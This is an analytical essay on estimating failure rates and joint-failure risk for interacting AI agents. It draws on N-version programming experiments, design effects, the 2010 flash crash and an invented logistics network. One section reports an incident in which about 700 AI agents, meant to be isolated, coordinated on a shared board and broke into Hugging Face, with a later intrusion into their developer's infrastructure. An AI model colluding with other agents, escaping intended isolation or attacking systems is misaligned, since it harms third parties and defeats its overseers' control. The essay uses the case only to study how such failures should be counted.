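
A more promising source is a simple mechanism that stops the catastrophe whatever the agents do. If the booking platform cancelled every hold on a berth, train or lorry after an hour, agents could not stay stuck waiting for one another to release their holds. The platform could be ordinary software, small enough to check thoroughly. Littlewood and Strigini cite the absence of deadlock as an example of a property that engineers can prove for a communication protocol.

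Such a proof would cover only the protocol as written, though. Agents might book the same berth again the moment their hold expired, or make private agreements outside the platform. The proof also wouldn't cover other interaction failures, such as a price collapse. Bishop and colleagues warn that a safety monitor can't be assessed separately from the vehicle it protects, because the vehicle determines which dangers the monitor has to handle. The same applies to a booking platform and its agents. A 90% prior for this one kind of lock-up could be reasonable after hostile testing of the platform, but it would be a judgement about that specific mechanism. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the general problem of justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars was unsolved.

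### When the first failure is the catastrophe

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner argue that only large-scale deployment can resolve the remaining uncertainty about safety, but that this uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. They propose to manage this uncertainty by combining testing and sound engineering with feedback after release and a strong safety culture.

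The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects that bootstrapping, or expanding deployment based on a clean record, exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developers think their system is "probably perfect". Its slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), add that testing without a driver is itself unsafe and that bootstrapping does not fix this. The talk proposes basing each expansion on the whole safety argument instead of on miles driven.

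The objection is decisive against operators who start with no prior knowledge, as the coin tosses show. It is weaker against those with a well-supported prior, since they can state the risk of each stage in advance and let a regulator refuse it. But limiting the risk this way doesn't make it acceptable to people who never agreed to it.

Staged deployment helps less the more damage the first failure does, because stopping afterward prevents only later failures. A robotaxi company whose tenth car hits a lamp post can stop before it has a thousand cars. The method of Bishop and colleagues requires stopping after a failure, because one failure proves that there was a fault and reduces confidence to zero.

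In the doubling example, the first lock-up would cut off one region, and the operators could then halt the agents in the others. But the first lock-up might not happen until the agents were running in many regions. If they cause one lock-up per 500 region-months on average, they would have a 60% chance of getting through the first 256 region-months without one. If each stage lasted a month, the next stage would put them in 256 regions at once.

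If all regions share one network, the first lock-up stops supplies everywhere. The operators then have to consider the chance of any lock-up during the network's life, which could be close to 10% with a 90% prior. A clean record does little to reduce this chance if the planned life is much longer than the record, because a fault could be too rare to have shown up yet. To keep the chance below 1%, the operators would need a prior of about 99% before they connected the regions.

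Keeping the regions apart limits the damage, but it also prevents the interactions between regions that the full network will have, so the early stages provide less evidence about the full network. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in an old setting replace only about 120 in a new one, even though the assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no more dangerous.

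## Why evidence about single agents does not bound joint failures

A joint failure occurs when two or more agents fail on the same occasion. Multiplying those agents' individual failure rates gives its probability only if they fail independently. Testing agents one at a time is much cheaper than running a whole network, and a failed test harms nobody, but it doesn't show whether their failures are independent.

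Suppose a lock-up in the invented logistics network required three agents to mishandle their bookings in the same deal, and each agent does so at most once in 10,000 deals. Multiplying the three rates gives at most one lock-up per trillion deals, or one every 1,000 days at a billion deals a day. By the rule of three, 30,000 deals per agent without a mishandled booking, or 90,000 in total, would be enough to support this figure, while showing it directly would take 3 trillion deals without a lock-up.

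The shortcut works only if the agents fail independently and a lock-up requires some agent to fail. Engineers have studied independence for decades, mostly in programs that back one another up.

### Three programs and a vote

In N-version programming, which dates from 1977, several teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side and vote on each output, so if one of three versions is wrong, the other two can outvote it. The method used to be too expensive for most purposes because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

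Butler and Finelli worked through an example in which three versions run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. The system fails if at least two versions are wrong on the same input.

1. If the versions fail independently, the chance that a particular pair is wrong together is a millionth of a millionth, or one in a trillion.
2. There are three pairs, so the system fails in about three of every trillion runs.
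3. At 3,600 runs an hour, its chance of failing in an hour is 1.08 in 100 million.

Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero, if no two versions are ever wrong on the same input, to about one in a hundred. Their upper figure counts every error by any version as a system failure. But a system failure takes at least two errors, so the true maximum is about half that, or 0.54% an hour. A single version would fail in 0.36% of hours, so in the worst case voting makes the system less reliable than one version alone.

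Tests of the separate versions cannot show where in this range the system lies. The chance that versions A and B are both wrong can be written as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)].

The product can be calculated from tests of each version alone. The term in brackets measures dependence, and its size can be found only by observing the versions together. The system fails whenever any pair is wrong together, so its failure rate is at least as high as each pair's. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also be wrong together less than once in a billion hours. Showing this for one pair takes 3 billion failure-free hours, the same as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a formula without these joint terms, though they did not rule it out.

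A long test can miss the dependence. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. Over 100 years of testing, the three versions would fail about 26 times in total, but there would be a 92% chance that no two failed together. Testers who saw 26 separate failures might well conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a system failure rate of three per 10 billion hours, when the true rate would be over 300 times higher. If they did not assume independence, 100 years without a coincident failure would support only an upper bound of about 3.4 system failures per million hours.

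Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but cannot show that it holds for ultra-reliable software.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently used programs that failed often enough for researchers to observe. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program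 that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input was expected. Eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 required.

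Voting would still have helped. A single version failed on 702 inputs on average. The published counts imply that in a random group of three, at least two versions would fail together on about 37 inputs, compared with about one if failures were independent. A vote among three versions would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, rather than over 600.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it measured a casual classroom process, the program was too small and the testing was inadequate. Their own experiment used paid two-person teams and stricter rules. They removed 82 faults from six versions before accepting the versions, and they reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82.

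In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested independence. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to write different programs. Meanwhile, a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA had repeated the analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group reported this in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs in that study were developed in much the same way as those at UCLA.

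The critics' objections about the students and the program, which took only a few hundred lines of code, were reasonable. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they tested and did not claim that N-version programming never works. But the critics offered no data showing that a stricter process makes failures independent, and the NASA result is evidence against that claim.

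### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students worked separately, at two universities 3,000 miles apart, yet the correlated failures involved programs from both. One participant with over ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

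One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. Other coincident failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they looked at how each program processed the inputs that triggered the failures.

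Multiplying two versions' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together if the same inputs are hard for both. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each version independently has a 10% chance of failing on it, and neither fails on other inputs. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000, so multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in 100 million. But both versions fail together on one in 100 hard inputs, so the true rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This is 1,000 times higher, even though the versions fail independently on any given input.

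The difficulty of an input is the chance that a newly written version fails on it. The chance that two such versions fail together is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. This equals the product of their separate failure chances only if every input is equally hard. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a theory of coincident errors, which showed that even a small probability of such errors removes much of the expected benefit of redundancy.

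Some inputs would be hard for agents too. A port might announce that it will close on 04/03, which could mean 4 March or 3 April, and agents that use the same AI model would probably misread it in the same way. Using different models should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that leading models share much of their training data.

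### Harm when every agent works

N-version programs all do the same task, and the system fails only if some of them give wrong answers. Interacting agents do different tasks, and they can cause harm even if each one follows its specification.

Three agents can lock up together even if every agent and every pair of agents has a failure rate of zero. Suppose one berth, one train and one lorry are free. Agent A books the berth and then the train, agent B books the train and then the lorry, and agent C books the lorry and then the berth. Each keeps its first booking while it waits for the second. Any agent tested alone succeeds every time, and so does any pair. If A holds the berth and is waiting for B's train, for example, B can still get the lorry, finish its job and release the train. But if all three make their first booking at the same moment, each waits for another forever.

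Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove more generally that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. They also show that a tester who can only observe a single agent's responses must, in the worst case, check every possible context. If a context has ten entries and each can take ten values, that means 10 billion checks. Many real agents may be far easier to verify, but proving each one safe separately would still not prove that the group is safe.

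Tests of single agents can also overstate the risk of joint failure. Darius and colleagues note that bad behaviour by a component does not always harm the system. An agent that sometimes gives up its berth too early would do badly when tested alone, but it might prevent a lock-up.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this problem the "agent-system evaluation gap". They recommend running all the agents together in a controlled environment, in the configuration their operators plan to deploy, for many rounds, because interaction failures often take time to develop. They also recommend starting with a few agents and later introducing faults such as delayed or contradictory messages. This is good advice, but they admit that current methods rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between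 testing and deployment. The tests also require many runs. The number of possible system states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run because the same starting state can lead to different outcomes.

Even when a group of agents fails in a test, researchers often can't tell what the interaction between them contributed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, distinguishes four possibilities. Interaction may leave a failure unchanged, make it worse, or cause it, or the failure may concern a security property that exists only among several parties. The survey found 21 works that tested for either of the first two. Where a single agent can fail in a comparable way, researchers can run the same attack on one agent and on the group. A lock-up has no single-agent counterpart, so researchers would have to keep the network and vary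 how its agents interact.

### Counting the combinations

Testing groups of agents directly would start with pairs. A network with 100 types of agent has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of different types. By the rule of three, bounding one pair's failure rate at one in a million interactions takes 3 million interactions without a failure, so testing every pair separately takes about 15 billion. Testing pairs may still not be enough, as the example with A, B and C shows.

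| Types in a group | Number of different groups | Clean interactions needed | Time at a billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 15 billion | 15 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 485 billion | 1.3 years |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 11.8 trillion | 32 years |
| 5 | 75 million | 226 trillion | 618 years |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 52 billion billion | 142 million years |

The last column, including the fifteen days for all the pairs, assumes that every group interacts equally often. Suppose instead that two types of agent each account for 0.1% of the network's activity and choose their partners at random. They would meet in two of every million deals, or 2,000 times a day, and would take about four years to reach 3 million deals.

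The table also gives 95% confidence for each group separately, so with 4,950 pairs, up to about 250 of the bounds could be wrong by chance. Being 95% confident that all of them are right takes 11.5 million clean interactions per pair, or 57 billion in total. One in a million is also a lax limit for a catastrophe, since it would allow 1,000 lock-ups a day among a billion daily deals.

Bounding the overall lock-up rate for the present mix of agents takes less evidence, because operators can use the network's total record without dividing it by pair. Adding up separate bounds for the 4,950 pairs would exaggerate the risk, as adding the bounds for ten machine components did. Someone who wants to vouch for a particular pair needs separate evidence for it, for example when two firms that hardly ever dealt with each other have just signed a large contract.

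### Sharing evidence between pairs

A developer might reply that the 4,950 pairs are not unrelated, because the 100 types of agent may use only five AI models between them. If a pair's failure rate depended only on its models, there would be 15 kinds of pair, including pairs that share a model, and 45 million failure-free interactions would cover them all. If every pair had the same failure rate, 3 million would be enough.

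This reply has some merit, because similar agents probably do fail in similar ways. But pooled evidence directly bounds only the average failure rate. Spread evenly over 4,950 pairs, 3 million interactions come to about 606 per pair. If one pair locks up once in every 1,000 interactions and the others never do, there is still a 55% chance that the pooled record contains no lock-ups. The average rate would be below one in a million, but the two firms whose agents form that pair would still face repeated lock-ups.

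Using evidence from one pair of agents to judge another assumes that the differences between the pairs don't affect the failure. For lock-ups, the order in which agents make bookings matters, and that order might depend on one line in an agent's instructions rather than on its model. Two agents can lock each other up if one books a berth before a train and the other books the train first, but not if both book in the same order. Even a billion clean deals between agents that book in the same order would provide no evidence about how often mixed pairs lock up. The emergency-vehicle experiment with American and Indian driving rules had the same structure.

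Butler and Finelli raised a similar difficulty with models that predict joint failures from quantities measurable in a reasonable time. Such a model needs a known formula connecting those quantities to joint failures. Researchers can find this formula only by studying systems that fail fairly often, and confirming that it still holds for very reliable systems would take far more testing than assessing a single system directly.

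Sharing is much easier to justify when people understand what causes the failure. If the booking platform made every agent book berths first, then trains, then lorries, no number of agents could get stuck waiting for one another in a circle. Engineers could prove this from the platform's rules without testing any pairs. This booking order would remove the joint term, but only for this kind of lock-up.

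### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Even if component failures are not independent, the chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the components' separate chances of failing.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a care-home robot that an AI agent controls. Three layers of checks cover whether the plan is permitted, whether the robot is approved for its surroundings, and whether its movements are physically safe. In this example, the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, so they fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. Those failure rates add up to 23%, so all three layers work at least 77% of the time.

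| What one knows or assumes about the layers | Chance that all three work |
|---|---|
| Only the three separate figures | at least 77.0% |
| The layers fail independently | 78.7% |
| The second works 94% of the time when the first has, and the third 96% when both have | 85.7% |

Given only the layers' separate figures, the highest possible value is 90%, because the system can't do better than its weakest layer. Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound of 83.0%, assuming a 2% chance that any given pair of layers fails together. That bound is wrong, because it exceeds the exact value of 82.6% that they calculate from the same assumptions. Their formula adds back the overlap between every pair but doesn't subtract the chance that all three layers fail. Adding back only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

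In this example, dropping the assumption of independence lowers the probability of safety that can be guaranteed by less than two percentage points, because the robot is unsafe if even one layer fails. The reduction is larger with many unreliable components. If 20 components each work 95% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 36% if they fail independently, but without that assumption it could be as low as zero.

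The bounds are weakest where safety depends on several things not failing at once. If two safeguards each fail once in a million times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a trillion times. Without independence, the best available bound on joint failure is one in a million, the same as for one safeguard alone. The three logistics agents at the start of this section each mishandle at most one deal in 10,000. Multiplying their rates gave one lock-up every 1,000 days, but the separate rates cannot rule out that their mistakes always coincide, which would cause 100,000 lock-ups a day.

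Even these cautious bounds cover only harm that begins with a failed component. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their architecture to single agents and call extending it to several the most important unfinished work in the field. They suggest adding a layer to trace each message between agents back to a person authorised to send it. That could stop one agent from misleading another, but it would not prevent a lock-up among agents whose bookings are all authorised.

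For interacting agents, the sum therefore needs another term. The chance of harm is at most the chance that some agent fails plus the chance of harm when every agent works as specified. Testing agents separately can reduce the first term almost to zero, but it does not bound the second.

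## The unit of exposure when many agents share one system

The record of all the agents operating together is the most direct evidence about harm that occurs when every agent works as specified, and it grows very fast. If deals in the invented logistics network are independent, three days without a lock-up are enough to bound its probability at one in a billion per deal. A network ten times as busy would reach the same bound in about seven hours. An optimist could conclude that the million-year test is a problem for slow machines, and that a week of live operation is enough for agents.

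The argument works for harms that affect one deal at a time. For example, a small haulage firm that makes 10,000 deals a year might be charged twice for one of them. After three days without a double charge anywhere in the network, the firm can put its own risk of one at no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Nearly all of the evidence comes from other firms' deals, which add nothing to this firm's risk.

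A lock-up is different because it stops the firm's lorries no matter whose deal caused it. The firm is exposed to every deal in the network, so the three-day bound still allows a lock-up every day.

More generally, if a network makes *v* deals a year and has run for *T* years without a lock-up, the upper bound per deal is 3/(*vT*). Multiplying by the *v* deals of the coming year gives an upper bound of 3/*T* lock-ups a year. The volume cancels out because making more deals lowers the bound for each deal but adds chances for a lock-up in the same proportion.

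| Clean record | Bound per deal at a billion deals a day | Bound per deal at ten billion a day | Bound for the whole network at either volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | 365 a year |
| 1 year | 1 in 122 billion | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 1 in 12 trillion | 3 a decade |
| 300 years | 1 in 36.5 trillion | 1 in 365 trillion | 1 a century |

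Growth in the number of deals makes the result worse. If the number doubles every year and the chance of a lock-up per deal stays the same, the bound for the coming year is six lock-ups after one clean year, four after two and 3.4 after three. It never falls below three, because each new year contains more deals than all the earlier years combined.

### Deals that fail together

Deals that share a port, a storm or an AI model may well succeed or fail together. If they do, a billion of them provide less information than a billion independent deals. Survey statisticians and medical researchers have the same problem with pupils from one classroom or patients from one clinic, and they correct for it with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives this as 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between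 them. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same amount of information.

The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures. If each of *m* deals fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, that variance is *mp*(1 − *p*). If any two deals have correlation *r*, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of deals adds *rp*(1 − *p*). The total is *mp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), which is the variance for independent deals multiplied by the design effect.

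For rare failures, *r* is roughly the chance that a deal fails, given that another deal in its cluster has failed. A failed deal therefore has about (*m* − 1)*r* other failures in its cluster on average, and the design effect is about the average number of failures in that cluster, including the deal itself.

Suppose the network's billion daily deals take place at 1,000 ports, a million at each, and *r* is 0.01 within a port. The design effect is then about 10,000, so the billion deals carry about as much information as 100,000 independent ones.

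| Correlation within a port | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rule-of-three bound per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 billion | 1 in 333 million |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 500 million | 1 in 167 million |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 9.9 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 10,001 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |

Most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, according to the educational guide. A correlation of 0.01 would hardly matter in a classroom, where groups of 20 students would give a design effect of 1.19. In clusters of a million, the same correlation removes 99.99% of the information. More deals at the same ports would not restore it, because a port's deals on one day can never provide more information than 1/*r*, or 100, independent ones. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme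 case, in which all the patients in a cluster are identical and there is no advantage in measuring more than one.

### A rough guide when nothing has failed

A record with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation *r*, so its value has to come from another source. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effective sample size as *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the variance of the estimated *p*, estimating both from the data. If nothing has failed, both are zero and the effective sample size is undefined.

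*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the correlation of measured values can differ greatly from the correlation that matters for extremes, so the network's operators could be misled if they relied on how strongly frequent, ordinary delays correlate at each port. Noonan constructs pairs of values whose overall correlation is zero, although the correlation between their being in the top tenth is 0.44. The difference was smaller in a language model's scores on 11,873 reading questions. Scores for questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated, but the correlation between their being in the top tenth was 0.064.

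The error can also go the other way. In a collection of documents that Noonan analysed, the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Using everyday delays to judge how clustered lock-ups are could therefore overstate or understate the clustering.

Even a correct value of *r* would not be enough to apply the rule of three, because the rule depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, and that chance can differ enormously between two networks with the same *r*. Noonan's result concerns the variance of an estimate in large samples, and he warns that the effective sample size is not an exact replacement for the real one in a guarantee. His theorem does not ensure accuracy as the rate approaches zero.

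In one such network, 1% of a port's deals fail on occasional bad days, and none fail on other days. If 1,000 port-days pass without a failure, the upper bound on the rate of bad days is 3 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the 1% of deals that fail on a bad day gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000 deals, the same bound that the effective sample size implies.

In the other network, 99% of failed deals are isolated accidents, and the remaining 1% belong to standstills in which every deal at a port fails. The correlation is again 0.01. But isolated accidents would almost certainly have occurred within a billion deals unless they were extremely rare, so a record with no failures puts the bound at about 3 in a billion, 10,000 times lower than in the first network.

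That low figure holds only if standstills account for 1% of failed deals. Without this assumption, the clean record puts an upper bound on the standstill rate of 3 per 1,000 port-days. This bound requires the port-days to be independent, but it holds however correlated the deals at a port are. For a failure that disables a whole cluster, it is safest to count clusters rather than the deals inside them.

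### One network, one exposure

When a lock-up stops the whole network, there is only one cluster, and exposure is measured in system-years. Bounding the rate at one lock-up a century takes 300 years without one. Counting in days doesn't reduce the time needed, because 365 days without a lock-up still can't rule out a rate of three a year.

Counting days as independent can also make a clean record seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the agents switch to a new version of a shared AI model every January. Nine versions in ten are harmless, and the tenth causes an average of five lock-ups a year, so the long-run average is one lock-up every two years. If the risk were constant at that average, the network would have a 61% chance of getting through its first year without a lock-up. With the risk concentrated in the bad versions, the chance is 90%, so a clean first year is weaker evidence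 that the long-run average is low.

Waiting 300 years is impractical, so operators may try to count more systems instead. Thirty regions that each run for ten years without a lock-up provide 300 region-years, enough to bound the average rate at one lock-up per region per century. The table applies the same idea to failures of different sizes, assuming ten years without any of them and that each deal, port or region can fail separately.

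| Failure | Exposures in ten clean years | Bound per exposure | Bound for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-booked berth | 3.65 trillion deals | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 3 a decade |
| Standstill at one of 1,000 ports | 10,000 port-years | 1 in 3,333 | 3 a decade |
| Lock-up in one of 30 regions | 300 region-years | 1 in 100 | 3 a decade |
| National lock-up | 10 system-years | 3 in 10 | 3 a decade |

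The last column is 3/*T* again. Splitting the country into smaller systems does not reduce the number of failures consistent with the record, but it does limit how much each failure stops. This matters because three national lock-ups in ten years would probably end the use of agents in freight, while three double-booked berths would be an excellent result.

Whether regions count as separate systems depends on the cause of the failure. A flood in the north may leave the south untouched, so for lock-ups that begin with floods, the regions might supply close to 300 region-years. If all the agents install the same update on the same night, a faulty update would hit every region at once, so the record for that cause is only ten system-years. Failures can also spread through trade between regions, because a lorry stuck in the north can't collect its next load in the south. Before counting 30 systems,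 the operators would have to show that the regions share no cause of failure and can't pass failures to each other. Separate company names or booking platforms don't establish either.

The average over 30 regions can also hide one region that is far more dangerous than the rest, just as pooled evidence can hide one bad pair of agents.

### The flash crash of 2010

US stock trading had a market-wide failure on 6 May 2010, among vast numbers of ordinary transactions. Share prices fell by more than 5% within five minutes and then rebounded by as much within ten. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, America's futures and securities regulators, describes the speed and scope of these movements as unprecedented.

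Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders and their programs completed 7.1 million trades. In about 102,000 of these, the price was at least 10% below its 2:40 level. In more than 11,000, it was at least 90% below, and some shares sold for a penny.

Counting these trades as separate failures would have made the crash look impossible in advance. Traders exchanged 19.4 billion shares that day, 2.2 times the daily average in late 2009. Suppose nobody had sold a share at such a sudden discount during the previous 252 trading days, at average volume. An analyst who treated each share as an independent trial would have calculated an upper bound of 0.03 such shares for 6 May, even allowing for the heavy trading, but the actual number was 34 million. An analyst who counted clean trading days instead would have calculated an upper bound of three market-wide events a year, which is consistent with a single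 crash.

Large hedging orders also seem to have been carried out before without causing a crash. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, describes how one firm sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:51. According to the regulators' report, this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. This time the order changed how other participants behaved. Prices fell so fast that many firms could not tell real trades from faulty data, so they cut back or stopped trading. Offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000.

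Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together the firms removed most of the buyers. The crash therefore fits the definition of an interaction failure, except that the participants were people and conventional trading programs rather than AI agents.

Berman reports that the shortage of buyers that afternoon began in the futures market and reached the stock market within minutes. CFTC and SEC attribute the link to traders and strategies that operate across both markets. Before then, someone might have counted the two markets as separate systems, because they had different regulators and E-minis traded on a single exchange while shares traded on many.

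The shares did not all fail together, though, and about 86% of securities were within 10% of their 2:40 price even at their lowest point. The market was therefore partly divided into separate systems for someone who held a single share, although a regulator who wanted to prevent market-wide crashes would count 6 May as one failure of one system.

### One break-in or 700?

In July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

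For estimating how often agents like these will attack somebody, this incident counts as one failure, because the participants were in contact and their actions were not independent. Treating them as independent makes the estimate far too precise. If OpenAI had launched exactly 30,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 2.5%. Anyone who believed that interval would expect about 700 attackers among the next 30,000 agents, but there might be none, or several thousand.

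One incident in one experiment gives a much wider range, with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.03 to 5.6 expected incidents per experiment. Even that interval overstates the evidence, since people are studying this experiment because something went wrong in it. A fair estimate would need the number of similar experiments that had no attack.

The design effect gives the same count. Each attacker acted alongside 699 others, so the design effect is about 700, and dividing the 700 attackers by it gives a count of one. The result is the same whether the cluster is the 1,200 agents on the board or all 30,000 in the example. The correlation would be about 0.58 in the smaller cluster and 0.02 in the larger, but multiplying each by the number of other agents in its cluster gives 699.

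The figure of 700 matters for severity because an attack by 700 agents is harder to stop than an attack by one. A developer trying to limit the damage would also want to know that 58% of the agents on the board joined in and about 500 did not. That percentage comes from a single cluster, so it is weak evidence of what would happen on another board.

Counts of agents also depend more than counts of incidents on how thorough the investigation is. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says that people had previously believed only one or two agents were directly involved. The revised number of attackers was several hundred times higher, but it was still one incident.

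Incidents can also be hard to separate. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. These are further failures if they would have happened without the attack on Hugging Face, but if they shared a cause with it, counting them separately would overstate the number of independent failures. A sensible report would give the number of incidents, the number of agents in each, and the rule for telling incidents apart.

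The case also shows why it is risky to count agents as separate systems just because their developer intended to separate them. Before July, an analyst could have treated every agent in such an experiment as an independent exposure, and the calculation would have depended on isolation that failed.

### Failures without a denominator

For most AI systems, as for most driverless cars, nobody publishes the exposure needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports. They classed 72 of its 126 incidents as reliability problems, and 29 of the 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. Journalists rarely report harmless failures, so that percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general. The database also can't supply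 a failure rate, because the exposure data are missing.

Five years later, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that exposure is still rarely recorded, "so counts are not rates". They use incident reports to classify causes but decline to estimate frequencies from the reports. They likewise consider a new registry of agent incidents useful for looking up cases but not for estimating frequencies.

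Their analysis of self-driving tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019 shows that failure counts can mislead when they ignore distance driven. The failures were disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven so much farther that their rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593.

The same data show clustering. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the monthly counts around their trend should equal their mean. Pan and colleagues found variance-to-mean ratios close to one for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for another developer, Pony AI. The ratio works much like a design effect, so Waymo's 224 disengagements carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and Pony AI's 43 about as much as 14.

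Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The improvement was almost statistically significant under the Poisson model, but after the correction for clustering it could easily have been chance. Pony AI's rate fell by about 14% a month, which was still significant after the correction. The correction does not identify the cause of the clustering, which might be changes in routes or in the fleet. The cars mostly drove separately. Agents that interact all day have more ways to fail together, so their failures could easily be more clustered than the cars'.

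A better model would distinguish failures that start on their own from those triggered by other failures. Pan and colleagues describe such a model for the perception software of self-driving cars, in which an error in one module temporarily raises the error rate of the modules that depend on it. In a simulation with injected errors, their model fitted better than one that treated the modules as independent.

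Such a model would help with interaction failures because their size depends heavily on how many further failures each one triggers. If each failure triggers *k* others on average, and *k* is below one, an incident contains an average of 1/(1 − *k*) failures. That is two failures when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small change in how agents react to one another could therefore turn minor incidents into large ones, even if incidents begin no more often than before.

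Nobody can yet estimate these quantities for agents in real use. According to Pan and colleagues, there is still no long-running field log that records failures together with exposure, software versions and the connections between agents. They suggest measuring exposure in task-hours or in tool calls, which are the times an agent uses another program.

Those units suit failures of single agents. For a lock-up, the log would also need to record how long each connected network had run, which regions and firms it included, and which models and updates they shared. Developers can count their own agents' tool calls, but none sees the whole network, so the operator of the booking platform or a regulator would have to record the rest. Even regulators can find this hard. After the flash crash, Berman's team needed about three months to assemble the stock exchanges' order data because each exchange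 used its own format.

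## When past operation does not resemble the dangerous situation

Even a complete log of the hypothetical logistics network would cover only the situations that came up while it ran. Most of the network's deals might have been made when transport was plentiful and a lock-up could not have happened.

### A bound belongs to a mix of situations

A system's operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in its use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability depends on this profile as well as on the software, so two people running the same program can have different failure rates.

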